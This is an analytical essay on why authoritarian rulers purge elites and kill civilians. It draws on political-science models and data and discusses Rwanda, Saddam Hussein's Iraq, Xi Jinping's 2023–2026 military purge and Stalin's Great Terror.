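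The ruler, or a faction around him, arms militias that his rivals don't control. Poor young men join for loot and status. The militias then attack an ethnic, religious or social group that has no share in power, and they force bystanders to take part, which makes the killing look popular. Local officials who owe their jobs to a rival must now help, stand aside or resist. Those who resist reveal their loyalties, and the militias can kill them. An open attack on the rival would have united his supporters, but violence against another group lets them abandon him quietly. Once they have, the ruler can purge him.

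In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists organised the murder of more than half a million Tutsi. They also killed Hutu reformers or drove them into hiding. Resistance was strongest in areas where the reformers dominated, and some officials there kept the killers out at first. Militias then arrived from other districts, and within two weeks the extremists controlled all the territory the Hutu government still held. Van der Maat sees a similar link between purges and mass killing in Cambodia, where Pol Pot's government had purged more than half of its highest-ranking members by 1979.

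Van der Maat compiled data on governments that killed at least 10,000 civilians in a year between 1950 and 2004. In about 60% of episodes, the killing took place where guerrillas were active and was meant to deprive them of support. In the other 40%, it reached areas that the government firmly controlled. Van der Maat found that this second kind of killing was closely linked to rivalry and purges inside the regime. He estimates that it has caused 8 to 11 million deaths since 1945, compared with fewer than 4 million battle deaths in wars between states.

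The best argument for this theory is that these leaders began killing when their position was weak. A leader who cared only about destroying a hated group would do better to secure his own position first. But the political scientist Scott Straus offers another explanation for Rwanda. He argues that the extremists turned to genocide in a desperate attempt to win their war against Tutsi rebels. They lost the war anyway, three and a half months later.

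Rivalry within the ruling elite is also far more common than mass killing. Coups, failed attempts or rumours of plots appear in 318 of the 2,564 country-years in van der Maat's data, but killing of this type began only 12 times. Ivory Coast, the subject of a chapter in van der Maat's later book, had both rivalry and a hostile ideology but no mass killing. Rivalry may help explain when such killing starts, but most threatened rulers don't resort to it.

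### Saddam Hussein changes his mind

Saddam Hussein used nearly every technique of coup-proofing. He put relatives in charge of the intelligence services whether or not they were qualified. *Purging Militaries*, which introduces a dataset of 1,007 military purges between 1965 and 2005, places him among the rulers who purged most often. *Double-Edged Swords* (Sudduth 2026) describes how Saddam routinely dismissed able officers and promoted loyal ones.

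After Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980, his army struggled to carry out complex operations. Sudduth explains that success on the battlefield can be dangerous for an officer under a ruler who fears a coup, because an officer who wins battles easily could also organise one. Officers learn to tell the ruler what he wants to hear, and those who often change posts never get to know their troops.

As the war went on, Saddam realised that he could also lose power if Iraq were defeated, either to the Iranians or to his own frustrated officers. He began to promote on merit and encouraged his commanders to train and to talk to one another. The army fought much better in 1987 and 1988. His character had presumably not changed, but losing the war had become a greater danger to him than having good generals.

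Saddam's forces killed tens of thousands of Kurdish civilians in the 1988 Anfal campaign, after he had relaxed his coup-proofing. This suggests that coup-proofing was not the main cause of his regime's violence against the public. Van der Maat classes Iraq's mass killing that year as an attack on the support of guerrillas, not as a way of defeating rivals inside the regime. The evidence is imperfect, because Saddam had relaxed his controls mainly to fight Iran and had put his cousin Ali Hassan al-Majid in charge of the Kurdish north. Still, a more competent army did not protect civilians, and it may have made the campaign easier to carry out.

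Two years later Saddam invaded Kuwait without seriously consulting his senior officers. Sudduth argues that he could take the risk because his purges had left nobody able to punish him for failure. A foreign coalition destroyed much of his army in 1991, and Shia Arabs and Kurds revolted. Forces that stayed loyal crushed the revolts and killed many thousands of people, and Saddam ruled for another twelve years. Coup-proofing had helped preserve a force that would fire on the public, but open revolt led him to use it.

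### Does coup-proofing cause the violence?

A ruler who feels threatened has reason both to guard against a coup and to repress the public, so the two could occur together even if neither caused the other.

The timing of coup-proofing counts against the simplest version of this explanation. *Military purges and the recurrence of civil conflict* (Braithwaite and Sudduth, 2016) summarises evidence that rulers coup-proof more when the risk of a coup is low, because officers who see coup-proofing coming when the risk is high may stage a coup first. Wright thinks Marcos fits this pattern. The main evidence that Marcos feared a coup is a diary entry from April 1972, but he had begun to narrow the leadership of his security forces before then. His reforms may have caused that fear by angering the officers who lost out.

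Coup-proofing can also create enemies among the public. Braithwaite and Sudduth cite studies of sub-Saharan Africa which found that civil war was more common where rulers excluded ethnic groups from power and where they maintained several ground forces. Most of the mass killing in van der Maat's data took place in wars against guerrillas, so this may be an important way that coup-proofing leads to civilian deaths. But not every technique is linked to more conflict. In dictatorships that had already had a civil conflict, Braithwaite and Sudduth found that removing top commanders was associated with about a 75% lower risk of renewed fighting.

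Visible unrest is a poor guide to what a ruler fears. In *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016), Ritter and Conrad therefore used rainfall to estimate how dissent affects repression, since rain can keep protesters at home without changing a government's wish to repress them. Using data from African provinces and American states, they found that where governments practised preventive repression, dissent had no significant effect on how much repression followed. A study that looks only at how police respond to protests would miss much of the link between fear and repression.

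The most direct statistical test suggests that coup-proofing does not generally make governments kill more. *Purging Militaries* compares purges with the number of unarmed civilians whom government forces deliberately killed in 108 authoritarian countries. Governments that had removed more than 100 officers at once in the previous five years killed fewer civilians, and other purges had no clear effect. A large purge may leave the army too disorganised or resentful to carry out a massacre.

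But purges are only one form of coup-proofing. The test doesn't measure whether a ruler has divided his police or recruited them from one group, the arrangements Greitens blames. It also leaves out torture and wrongful arrest, the harms badly informed police seem most likely to cause.

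## When do rulers purge the people around them?

In 1971 President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin. Most of the army still supported Amin, and he overthrew Obote. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey the general Sharif had chosen to replace him. Within 17 hours they had arrested Sharif and the new general and seized the main state buildings. Sharif was an elected leader, but an autocrat who dismisses a popular general runs the same risk.

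Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge when the people around them are temporarily too weak to fight back. Many political scientists had assumed that rulers purge most when a coup is most likely, but Sudduth points out that this is also when a purge is most dangerous, because it can set off the coup it was meant to prevent. Others, including Svolik, argued that rulers succeed by hiding what they are doing, but many purges are public. Kim Jong Un of North Korea, for example, dismissed his powerful uncle, Jang Song Thaek, in front of a party meeting.

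### Why would anyone tolerate a purge?

Sudduth's model has two players, a ruler and an elite that controls armed force, and runs over two periods. In the first period, the ruler decides how hard to purge. The elite sees this and either attempts a coup at once, which succeeds with probability *p1*, or waits, in which case the purge takes effect. In the second period, the ruler offers the elite a share of the regime's resources, and the elite either accepts or attempts a coup.

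Without a purge, a coup in the second period would succeed with probability *p2*. A purge of effort *c* reduces that chance to *p2*/(1 + *c*), so an effort of 1 halves it. Winning is worth *π* to the elite, which is less than 1 because fighting destroys part of the prize. A coup now is therefore worth *p1π*. Waiting is worth *p2π*/(1 + *c*), because the ruler will later offer just enough to make a coup not worth attempting. The elite tolerates the purge as long as waiting is worth at least as much as a coup now, which means that

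*c ≤ p2/p1 − 1.*

Suppose that *p1* is 0.2, *p2* is 0.5 and *π* is 0.8. If the ruler doesn't purge, he will later have to concede a share of 0.40. The hardest purge the elite will tolerate has an effort of 1.5, because if he purged any harder, they would do better to attack at once. A purge of 1.5 reduces the later chance of a successful coup from 0.5 to 0.2, and the share he must concede from 0.40 to 0.16.

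The purge saves the ruler 0.24, so he carries it out if his loss from it, *k*, is no more than that. In general, he purges only if *p1* is below *p2* and *k* is at most *π*(*p2* − *p1*). The table shows what happens when *p1* changes and the other numbers stay the same.

| Chance that a coup would succeed now | Hardest purge the elite tolerates | Share the ruler concedes later | Highest cost at which he purges |
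|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | None | None, because the elite attacks at once | He does not purge |

A ruler purges hardest when he is in the least immediate danger. The elite understands what he is doing, but a coup at that point would probably fail, and the purge removes only the strength the elite would have regained later.

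The model assumes that a purge takes time to weaken the elite, because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while, as Musharraf did. Killing many officers at once would weaken the elite immediately. Sudduth regards such purges as rare and argues that a ruler who can carry one out must already control the secret police. The model therefore explains how a ruler who starts as first among equals becomes dominant, but it is less useful for explaining why a ruler who already dominates his officials massacres them.

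In the model, both players also know the odds, so the ruler never provokes a coup by purging too hard. Obote and Sharif did provoke coups this way, presumably because they misjudged how much support their generals had.

### What the records show

To test the theory, Sudduth needed to identify times when elites were unusually weak, such as just after a successful coup. The coup has shown that many armed men support the new ruler, so anyone who dislikes him expects to find few allies, though that impression fades as loyalties change. Gaafar Nimeiry, for example, took power in Sudan in 1969 and within months dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of these officers later tried to overthrow Nimeiry, but too few others joined in, and Nimeiry's government executed him.

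Sudduth collected news reports on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. She counted it as a purge when a leader dismissed, demoted or replaced officers or security chiefs who seemed to threaten him. She left out dismissals for incompetence and the punishment of officers who had fought against a new ruler during his coup. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten.

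Her estimates imply that in their first year, rulers who had taken power in a coup had about three times the odds of purging that other rulers had, but only about a third of the odds of losing power to a coup. The two groups faced similar coup risks by the fifth year, and the difference in purging had almost disappeared by the tenth. Rulers who had come to power by other means were least likely to purge at the start, when they were most exposed to a coup.

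Sudduth also estimated each ruler's risk of a successful coup from factors such as economic growth, military spending and regime type. When the risk was one percentage point above its usual level in that country, the odds of a purge were about 7% to 10% lower. One point is a large change, since a typical ruler's estimated risk was below 3% a year. The result supports the theory, but rulers may have judged the danger differently from these statistical estimates.

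Character could explain part of the pattern, because men who seize power by force may be unusually aggressive. Sudduth answers that aggressive men should purge more throughout their time in office, whereas the difference she found between them and other rulers faded over time. Leaders who had purged more often were slightly more likely to purge again, so the difference didn't fade simply because these men ran out of rivals. But we would also expect past purges to predict new ones if some rulers are more ruthless than others.

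### Danger and cruelty can move in opposite directions

Sudduth's results show why purges may not track the danger a ruler faces, even if fear drives them. A ruler may leave a general alone while the general is strong enough to strike back, then arrest him in a year when nobody is plotting. An observer who sees no threat might conclude that the ruler is cruel by nature, when he actually fears what the general could do later.

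This makes the effect of a ruler's position harder to test. If purges in both dangerous and safe years count as evidence of fear, no timing of purges could count against that explanation. Sudduth avoids the problem by predicting that purges become more likely when the present danger falls below its usual level, so a study that found the opposite would count against her prediction.

A failed coup gives a ruler both a motive and an opportunity to purge, because it shows him who his enemies are and shows everyone else that they lost. In Sudduth's data, leaders who had survived a coup attempt had about twice the odds of purging as other leaders. *The Morning After* (Bokobza, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2022) also found that dictators were more likely to purge cabinet ministers, especially senior ones, after a failed coup. The one recorded attempt to reproduce its results had a mixed outcome.

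Harsh purges after a failed coup may help an authoritarian ruler stay in power. Easton and Siverson (2018) found in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* that among authoritarian leaders who survived a coup attempt, those who purged more severely stayed in power longer. They found no such advantage for democratic leaders. Raising or cutting military spending did not help leaders stay in power, so buying the army's loyalty may be a poor substitute for removing its plotters.

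However, these rulers may owe some of their survival to the weakness of the elites they purged rather than to the harshness of the purges. A ruler who can imprison hundreds of officers without provoking another revolt is probably stronger to begin with than one who dares to dismiss only a few. Sudduth's model also predicts that the weaker the elite is, the more harshly the ruler can purge it.

### Who goes, and what happens to them

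Among the 572 members of ruling bodies in Goldring and Matthews's data, dictators purged 32% of the founding members and 11% of those who joined later. The founders were more dangerous because they had bargained for their posts when the ruler badly needed them. They had filled their ministries with their own followers, and they knew from the original struggle for power which colleagues they could trust in a plot.

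This is compatible with Sudduth's account if a ruler wants to remove dangerous people but dares to do it only when they are temporarily weak. Powerful people are the hardest to purge, but Goldring and Matthews think that the ruler can choose his moment because he controls information, and that the victim's colleagues often prefer competing for his job to defending him.

The ruler must then decide what to do with the people he has removed. Each choice has its own dangers:

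- In the 1970s Angola's president, Agostinho Neto, expelled his interior minister, Nito Alves, from the ruling party's top body but left him free. Alves launched a coup, and his men killed seven hostages from the leadership before it failed.
- Stalin exiled Leon Trotsky, who spent years attacking him in print from abroad.
- Francisco Macías Nguema of Equatorial Guinea reportedly had ten of the twelve ministers in his first cabinet murdered. His nephew, the deputy defence minister, feared that he would be next, so he overthrew Macías and had him shot.

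Prison avoids some of these problems. A prisoner can't easily organise a revolt, his followers gradually find other patrons, and his friends may hope for his release. Dictators imprisoned half of the 46 founders they purged, compared with 8 of the 45 later arrivals. Goldring and Matthews argue in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* that Kim's execution of his uncle attracts attention but is not typical. Xi Jinping's imprisonment of rivals such as Bo Xilai, once the party chief of the city of Chongqing, is closer to the usual pattern.

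The sample is small and not random, and more than a quarter of the people in it served in the Soviet Politburo. Even if the pattern holds more widely, it does not protect people without powerful friends.

### Purges as a way to make officials work

These explanations all treat the victims as possible rivals, but some purges reach thousands of officials who could never seize power. Montagnes and Wolton (2019), in *Mass Purges*, model such purges as a way for a ruler to control people he can't easily supervise. He sees their results but not their effort or their commitment to his goals. The threat of removal pushes them to work harder, and removing those with poor results lets him replace people who are probably less committed.

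In this model, the severity of the punishment affects who is at risk. Officials can tell which results will keep them safe in a mild purge, but no level of performance guarantees safety in a violent one.

A purge that reaches too widely can also weaken the incentive to work. Suppose a hard-working official has a 5% chance of removal and a lazy one has a 25% chance. Hard work then reduces the risk by 20 percentage points. If the ruler widens the purge until the hard-working official's chance is 60% and the lazy one's is 70%, hard work reduces the risk by only 10 points, although everyone is more frightened.

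This gives a ruler a reason to harm officials even if he is sure that none of them could overthrow him. He harms them to get results, and much of the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong, because results depend partly on luck.

### China's generals

China is in the middle of its biggest military purge in half a century, according to The Straits Times' *Xi replaces anti-corruption leader in purge of China's army* (2026). Xi leads the Communist Party and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In July 2023 he began removing the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the country's top general and a long-time associate of Xi, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff.

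*The Purges Within China’s Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that China has officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022. Another 65 have gone missing from public view or may have lost their posts. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, the political scientist Taylor Fravel estimates that if all 101 are included, the purge has affected about 52% of the army's roughly 176 most senior posts.

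In August 2026 China removed Zhang and Liu from the state's Central Military Commission. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that this left Xi and one general as the only active members of a body that once had seven. In September the party's leaders expelled both men. *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, said they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions. Their cases then went to military prosecutors.

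In October, the party's Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures, including Zhang and Liu. The committee said that the party had removed serious hidden dangers from the armed forces, but that the dangers facing the party remained serious (Xinhua, *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee*, 2026). The campaign continued in November, when lecturers sent by the army spoke to more than 101,000 people in military units across the country, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026).

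### Why is Xi doing it?

The official explanation is corruption, which is widespread, but the political scientist Thomas Christensen, also writing for CSIS, calls the charge a red herring. He argues that the whole army has long been corrupt and that anyone near the top has paid bribes, taken them or tolerated them. If so, Xi could use corruption to justify removing almost any general, so it doesn't explain why he chose these ones.

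Wuthnow (2026), in *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?*, tested several explanations against the careers of 43 senior officers purged between 2023 and December 2025. One popular theory is that Zhang's network was fighting a rival group led by two other members of the commission, He Weidong and Miao Hua. Eighteen of the officers had served in the same command or region as He, and ten had a similar link to Miao. But most had no career link to either man, so a feud between the groups could explain only some of the removals.

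Wuthnow thinks Xi mainly wants an army that can fight. Xi has ordered it to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, which is a target for its abilities, not a date for an invasion. Almost all of the first 15 officers purged came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys weapons. In June 2024 Xi told senior officers to widen the fight against corruption. Of the next 25 officers purged, 21 came from other parts of the armed forces, and 16 were operational commanders. This resembles Montagnes and Wolton's idea of a purge that disciplines a whole organisation.

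The main difficulty for this explanation is that the purge has made the army less ready, at least for now. Zhang and Liu were among the few commanders with combat experience. In 2024 China responded within three or four days to events in Taiwan with large exercises, but in April 2025 it took 19 days and held a smaller, poorly planned drill. Bonny Lin of CSIS thinks the loss of commanders probably contributed, though the delay may have been political. Wuthnow accepts that the purge has probably set back Xi's plans. Xi may have judged that several bad years were worth a better army later, or he may care more about control than readiness.

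Control seems to best explain Zhang's removal. Once He Weidong was gone, Zhang and Liu were the only generals left on the commission with experience running operations, and Zhang was famous, respected and the son of a revolutionary hero. Wuthnow agrees that Xi may have seen him as an unacceptable threat. This fits Sudduth's model well. The earlier purges had removed many of the people who might have helped Zhang resist, but as the dominant general he could have built a new following had he stayed. In Sudduth's view, rulers often remove such people before they show any sign of disloyalty.

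The timing of Xi's two waves of purges also fits. Between 2012 and 2015 he mainly removed officers at about the level of an American two-star general. The second wave reached at least 18 officers at about the four-star level. Wuthnow suggests that Xi may at first have lacked the power to remove more senior men, or may have needed their support for his reforms. Xi's character presumably did not change much between the waves, but his power over the army did. He is also now 73, and some analysts think he is preparing for the struggle over his succession.

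These motives are hard to separate because a ruler may treat poor performance as disloyalty. Christensen thinks Xi either saw Zhang as a political threat or took Zhang's slow progress as a sign of disloyalty, and that it may be a mistake to argue over which mattered more. A general who reported honestly that the army would not be ready by 2027 could have seemed both incompetent and disobedient. Christensen warns that Zhang's successors now have a strong reason to send Xi only good news.

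The punishments in Xi's purge have so far been far milder than those in Stalin's purge of the Red Army, but Xi's purge could still make the public less safe. In 1989 several senior commanders at first opposed using the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. By mid-1992 the party had replaced six of the seven regional commanders. John Culver, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects Xi's purge to produce an army that would not resist such an order.

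## Why did Stalin's state kill hundreds of thousands who had plotted nothing?

Generals and ministers can overthrow a ruler, which gives him an obvious reason to purge them. Most of the people Joseph Stalin's police shot during the Great Terror of 1937 and 1938 had no such power. They were mainly former peasants, priests, petty criminals and members of ethnic minorities. Less than 10% of the Great Terror's victims belonged to the ruling Communist Party when the police arrested them, according to *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's (2002) biography of Stalin's police chief, Nikolai Ezhov. If a ruler's need to survive explains these deaths, it has to explain why he would kill people who were no danger to him.

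### From officials to everyone else

The terror began among officials. In August 1936 Stalin put former rivals on public trial as terrorists, and a month later he made Ezhov head of the NKVD, the security police. Arrests spread through the party and the government in early 1937. The police eventually arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the party's 1934 congress.

The NKVD turned next to the army. In May 1937 it arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other senior commanders and forced them to confess to plotting with Germany. On 11 June a closed military court sentenced him and seven others to death. The NKVD arrested 980 senior officers in the next nine days, according to *The Purge of the Red Army and the Soviet Mass Operations, 1937–38* (Whitewood, 2015). By November 1938 it had arrested nearly 10,000 army leaders, and the army had discharged about 35,000. The army later took back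 more than 11,000 of the purge's victims.

In July 1937 Stalin turned to the wider population. He told regional officials to register the criminals and former kulaks who had come home from camps and exile. Kulaks were peasants whom the state had classed as rich and driven off their land in the early 1930s. The officials had five days to report how many they proposed to shoot and how many to imprison. Ezhov used their figures to draft NKVD Order 00447, which the Politburo, the party's top committee, approved on 31 July. It set quotas for every region, totalling 75,950 people to shoot and 193,000 to imprison. The order also targeted priests, members of banned parties and veterans of the anti-Bolshevik White armies.

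In each region, a panel of three officials, usually the police chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor, passed sentence. An NKVD officer from Tyumen later testified that he had presented 50 or 60 cases an hour to his panel.

Many regions soon used up their quotas and asked for more. Omsk province started with a quota of 1,000 executions. Stalin agreed to raise it to 8,000, and by 10 December the local police had reported 11,050 death sentences. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) shows how the totals grew across the country.

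| Order 00447 | Executions | Prison or camp |
|---|---|---|
| Original quotas, July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases that the Politburo approved | 150,500 | 33,250 |
| Increases that the NKVD alone approved | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| Sentences by November 1938 | 386,798 | 380,599 |

It isn't certain who approved the increases in the third row. Jansen and Petrov think it was most likely Stalin, who could have done so in notes on incoming requests or by word of mouth.

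Alongside Order 00447, the NKVD ran "national operations" against Poles, Germans, Latvians, Finns, Greeks and others with ties to foreign countries. These had no quotas, so regional police chiefs could arrest as many people as they liked. They sent short case summaries to Moscow in albums, and officials there processed between 600 and 2,000 cases in an evening. About 74% of those sentenced in the national operations received the death penalty, compared with 50% under Order 00447. The Polish operation alone produced more than 111,000 death sentences. People outside the targeted nationalities were sentenced too. Only a little over a third of those sentenced in the German operation were Germans, and the rest included Russians who had been prisoners of war in Germany.

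The Politburo had meant to carry out Order 00447 in four months, but it kept extending the deadline. In mid-November 1938 Stalin ended the mass operations by decree. He replaced Ezhov with Lavrentii Beria and later had Ezhov shot.

### How many people died?

Published totals differ mainly because they cover different dates and different kinds of death. A handover document from when Beria took over the NKVD recorded 668,305 death sentences from October 1936 to 1 November 1938, which leaves out the last two weeks of killing. In 1953 the Interior Ministry counted 681,692 for 1937 and 1938. Werth's *The Great Terror, 1937-1938*, which uses figures revised in 2021, gives 690,000. Khlevniuk (2015), in *Top Down vs. Bottom-up*, prefers 740,000, a figure about 8.5% above the 1953 count that comes from a further examination of the security police's statistics.

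Much higher figures usually include people who died in custody. One such estimate, by the economist Michael Ellman, is 950,000 to 1.2 million deaths (cited in Zakharov and Sonin, 2025, *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*). Historians still don't know how fully the records include people who died under interrogation.

### Preparing for a war

Khlevniuk argues that Stalin expected a war and wanted to destroy a possible fifth column before the fighting began. A fifth column is a group inside a country that its rulers believe is ready to help a foreign enemy. The phrase came from the Spanish Civil War, which Stalin followed closely. In June 1937 he told his military leaders that Tukhachevsky's group had wanted to make "a second Spain" of the Soviet Union.

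Stalin had reasons to expect war. German troops had entered the Rhineland in March 1936, and Germany and Japan had signed a pact against international communism that November. Japan attacked China in July 1937. The following month the Soviet government began deporting Koreans from the Far East to Central Asia because it feared they would help Japan. It moved more than 170,000 of them. The national operations followed the same reasoning, since they targeted people with links to likely enemies.

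Vyacheslav Molotov, Stalin's closest deputy, defended the terror decades later by saying that thanks to 1937 the country had no fifth column during the war. He guessed that one or two victims in ten had been innocent, and summed up Stalin's policy as "better an innocent head less, than hesitations during the war".

The historian Arch Getty rejects this explanation. He argues that no foreign crisis threatened the country in the months around July 1937, and that Order 00447 does not mention a foreign threat. Khlevniuk replies that Getty leaves out the national operations, whose orders describe foreign spies at length, and that Stalin had dwelt on the danger of war in a speech that spring.

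Whitewood takes the fear of spies seriously but thinks Getty has a point about timing. Japan's invasion of China tied down the Japanese army, which made an attack on the Soviet Union less likely for the moment. Hitler's annexation of Austria in 1938 was more alarming, but Stalin did not respond with a new campaign. The expected war helps explain whom Stalin feared, but it doesn't explain why he acted that summer.

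### A spy scare in the army

Whitewood attributes the killings to Stalin's shock at what he thought he had found in his own army. Early in 1937 rumours reached Moscow that Soviet generals were secretly in touch with the Nazis. One came from a newspaper correspondent in Berlin, and another supposedly from the French minister of war. Germany may have planted some of them. Meanwhile senior officers complained that secret papers kept disappearing, and someone found one in a drawer at Moscow's National Hotel.

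In late April, NKVD men under arrest named Tukhachevsky as a conspirator, almost certainly under duress. On 10 May the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, sent Stalin a long report claiming that enemy agents had penetrated the army and done considerable damage. Stalin demoted Tukhachevsky that day but waited until 22 May to have him arrested, after the police had begun arresting and questioning his colleagues. Whitewood infers from the delay that Stalin wanted to be sure. The closed trial suggests haste, because a public trial would have taken months to rehearse.

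If foreign spies could reach the high command, they could presumably reach resentful peasants too. On 17 June the police chief of Western Siberia reported a large underground organisation with Japanese backing and supporters among exiled kulaks. On 28 June Stalin set up a panel to sentence its members to death, and the nationwide order to register kulaks followed within days. Whitewood admits that this link between the army purge and the mass killing is partly conjecture, because important documents remain classified.

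The historian James Harris argues more broadly that Soviet leaders' fears were sincere but exaggerated, because their intelligence services gave them bad information. Police chiefs had good reason to exaggerate. At a meeting in July 1937, Ezhov reportedly threatened those who were finding too few enemies, and several regional chiefs were dismissed or arrested that month. Another participant recalled that his colleagues competed to offer the largest numbers.

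Zakharov and Sonin dispute that Stalin was reacting to a plot he believed in. They studied the roughly 1,860 officers who held a general's rank in 1936, of whom the state executed at least 780. They reason that a ruler who knows of one plotter should arrest the people around him, while a ruler who only wants to make any future coup harder should spread arrests through the whole army. They found little sign that the victims were clustered. An officer was not much more likely to be a victim if his superior or subordinate had been one, and many of Tukhachevsky's former subordinates survived.

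This is good evidence against the idea that Stalin was hunting down one man's accomplices. It is weaker evidence against Whitewood's view that Stalin feared spies had infiltrated the whole army, because that fear would also have led to widespread arrests, especially of officers with foreign contacts. Zakharov and Sonin found that officers who had, for example, visited Germany on official business were at greater risk.

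### Killing on a 1% chance

Whether Stalin feared an existing plot or a future one, he could not tell who would join it. A simple calculation shows how a ruler in that position could decide to kill people who are almost certainly harmless. He kills a suspect when

*(chance of guilt) × (loss from sparing an enemy) > (chance of innocence) × (loss from killing a harmless person).*

Suppose sparing an enemy would hurt a ruler 100 times as much as killing a harmless person would. He would then kill anyone whose chance of being an enemy is above about 1%. If the multiple is 10, the threshold is about 9%, and if it is 1,000, about 0.1%.

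War raises the multiple, because an enemy who could only grumble in peacetime might blow up a railway bridge or open the front to an invader. Suppose a police file lists 1,000 former kulaks, 20 of whom would help an invader. The police can't tell which 20, so each person has a 2% chance of guilt. With a multiple of 10, the ruler leaves them all alone. When the approach of war raises it to 100, he has all 1,000 shot, including the 980 who would have done nothing.

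The ruler's character need not change between the two decisions, though a squeamish ruler would start with a higher threshold for killing. Ezhov told his regional chiefs that shooting an extra thousand people was "not such a big deal". Jansen and Petrov suspect that he was repeating Stalin's words.

Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011), in *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. In their model, a ruler falls if the share of enemies in the population exceeds some limit, and he can reduce that share by killing or imprisoning people. His police label each person as an enemy or as harmless, and some of the labels are wrong. The earlier version of the paper gives the share of the population he must remove as

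*m = (a − t) / (q − t),*

where *a* is the share of enemies at the start, *t* is the largest share he can survive, and *q* is the share of real enemies among the people whom the police label as enemies.

Suppose a ruler governs a town of 1,000 people, 100 of them his enemies, and can survive only by removing people until enemies make up no more than 5% of those left. The worse his police are at identifying enemies, the more people he has to remove.

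| Chance that each label is correct | People removed | Harmless people among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53 | 0 |
| 90% | 111 | about half |
| 70% | 321 | 255 |

The ruler in the last row knows that about four in five of his victims are harmless. He removes them anyway because he can't remove enough real enemies otherwise. A ruler secure enough to tolerate a larger share of enemies would remove fewer people.

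The archives give this some support. In 1930, during the campaign against the kulaks, the police could often recognise their targets by visible signs such as livestock. Moscow set a limit of 60,000 for camp sentences and executions, the police roughly kept to it, and the leadership refused when some provinces asked to deport more people than planned. By 1937 the supposed enemies were hidden, and Ezhov's order invited regions to apply for higher quotas. The model predicts more killing when enemies are harder to identify. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Stalin was also more powerful by 1937 and war was closer. Sonin (2008), in *The dictator’s approach to electoral patterns*, accepts that the historical facts are consistent with the model but can't prove it.

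### Confessions that supplied more enemies

The model takes the number of enemies as given, but in Stalin's Soviet Union the police invented many of them. Khlevniuk describes how the NKVD began with its own files on suspicious people, arrested some of them, and tortured them until they named accomplices. It then labelled friends, relatives and neighbours a "terrorist organisation". If police start with ten prisoners, and each prisoner names three new people who are arrested and tortured in turn, they will have 400 prisoners after three more rounds of arrests, even if no plot ever existed.

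Genuine tips from the public played a small part. One study of Tomsk case files found denunciations in fewer than 0.5% of them. When Ezhov asked regional offices to report the conspiracies that ordinary workers and farmers had helped expose, the Omsk police replied that there were none.

Stalin authorised the torture, and so helped to create the false evidence that seemed to justify his fears. In December 1937 he wrote "beat, beat!" beside one prisoner's name. In early 1939 he told officials that physical pressure was a correct method, though he complained that some policemen had used it on honest people.

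It is hard to say what Stalin believed. He could have known that the confessions were worthless and used them as a pretext. But his private notes resemble his public speeches. On a secret report about the Polish operation he wrote "Very good!" and told Ezhov to keep digging out "this Polish espionage mud". If he was pretending, he could have fooled only Ezhov and a few others. A man can also come to believe evidence he ordered his police to produce, especially if every report he receives agrees with it.

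Between February 1937 and September 1938, Stalin and a few colleagues approved lists that condemned 38,679 people to death before any trial, 3,167 of them on a single day. The lists mostly named party, state and army figures. For everyone else, Stalin approved categories and numbers and let the police choose the names.

### An army without its best officers

A leader who was only preparing for war would not have targeted his able officers, as Stalin seems to have done. Zakharov and Sonin found that, among officers of the same rank, younger ones were more likely to be victims of the purge. They take youth at a given rank as a sign of ability, since able men rise faster. After Germany invaded in 1941, the army promoted younger officers more readily than older ones, which suggests that Stalin had killed many of the kind of men he later needed. The evidence is only a correlation, but it fits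 the Red Army's disastrous first year of war.

The arrests also removed many of the people who ran industry. In July 1937, while the country was rearming, the Politburo ordered the arrest of all Germans working in defence plants.

The choice of victims makes more sense if Stalin, like Saddam Hussein, feared able generals as possible coup leaders. Saddam relaxed once he was losing a war, but Stalin purged his army before the war he expected had begun, so he could put his safety from his generals first. Khlevniuk adds that the Bolsheviks, who had come to power as a result of the First World War, saw defeat abroad and overthrow at home as a single danger.

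Killing harmless people can also create enemies. In the North Caucasus, thousands of Chechens and Ingush reportedly joined guerrilla bands during the terror, and insurgents there carried out 98 armed raids between February and December 1938. A ruler who considers only the risk of missing traitors will underestimate this danger.

### Did regional officials push Stalin into it?

Getty puts more weight on politics inside the party. The 1936 constitution had restored the vote to former kulaks, priests and other "alien" people, and elections were due in December 1937. In his account, regional party secretaries feared losing contested elections and pressed Stalin to let them destroy their opponents first.

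Khlevniuk replies that nobody has found evidence that Stalin ever planned genuinely competitive elections, or that the secretaries were strong enough to dictate anything to him. By July 1937, 24 of the 58 leading regional secretaries had lost their posts, usually before being arrested and shot, and by the end of the year almost all had. Getty's key example is Western Siberia, where the local party chief asked Moscow for permission to begin executions. Khlevniuk points out that Ezhov's deputy had told the region's police on 2 June to look into underground groups, so the supposed local initiative began with an instruction from Moscow.

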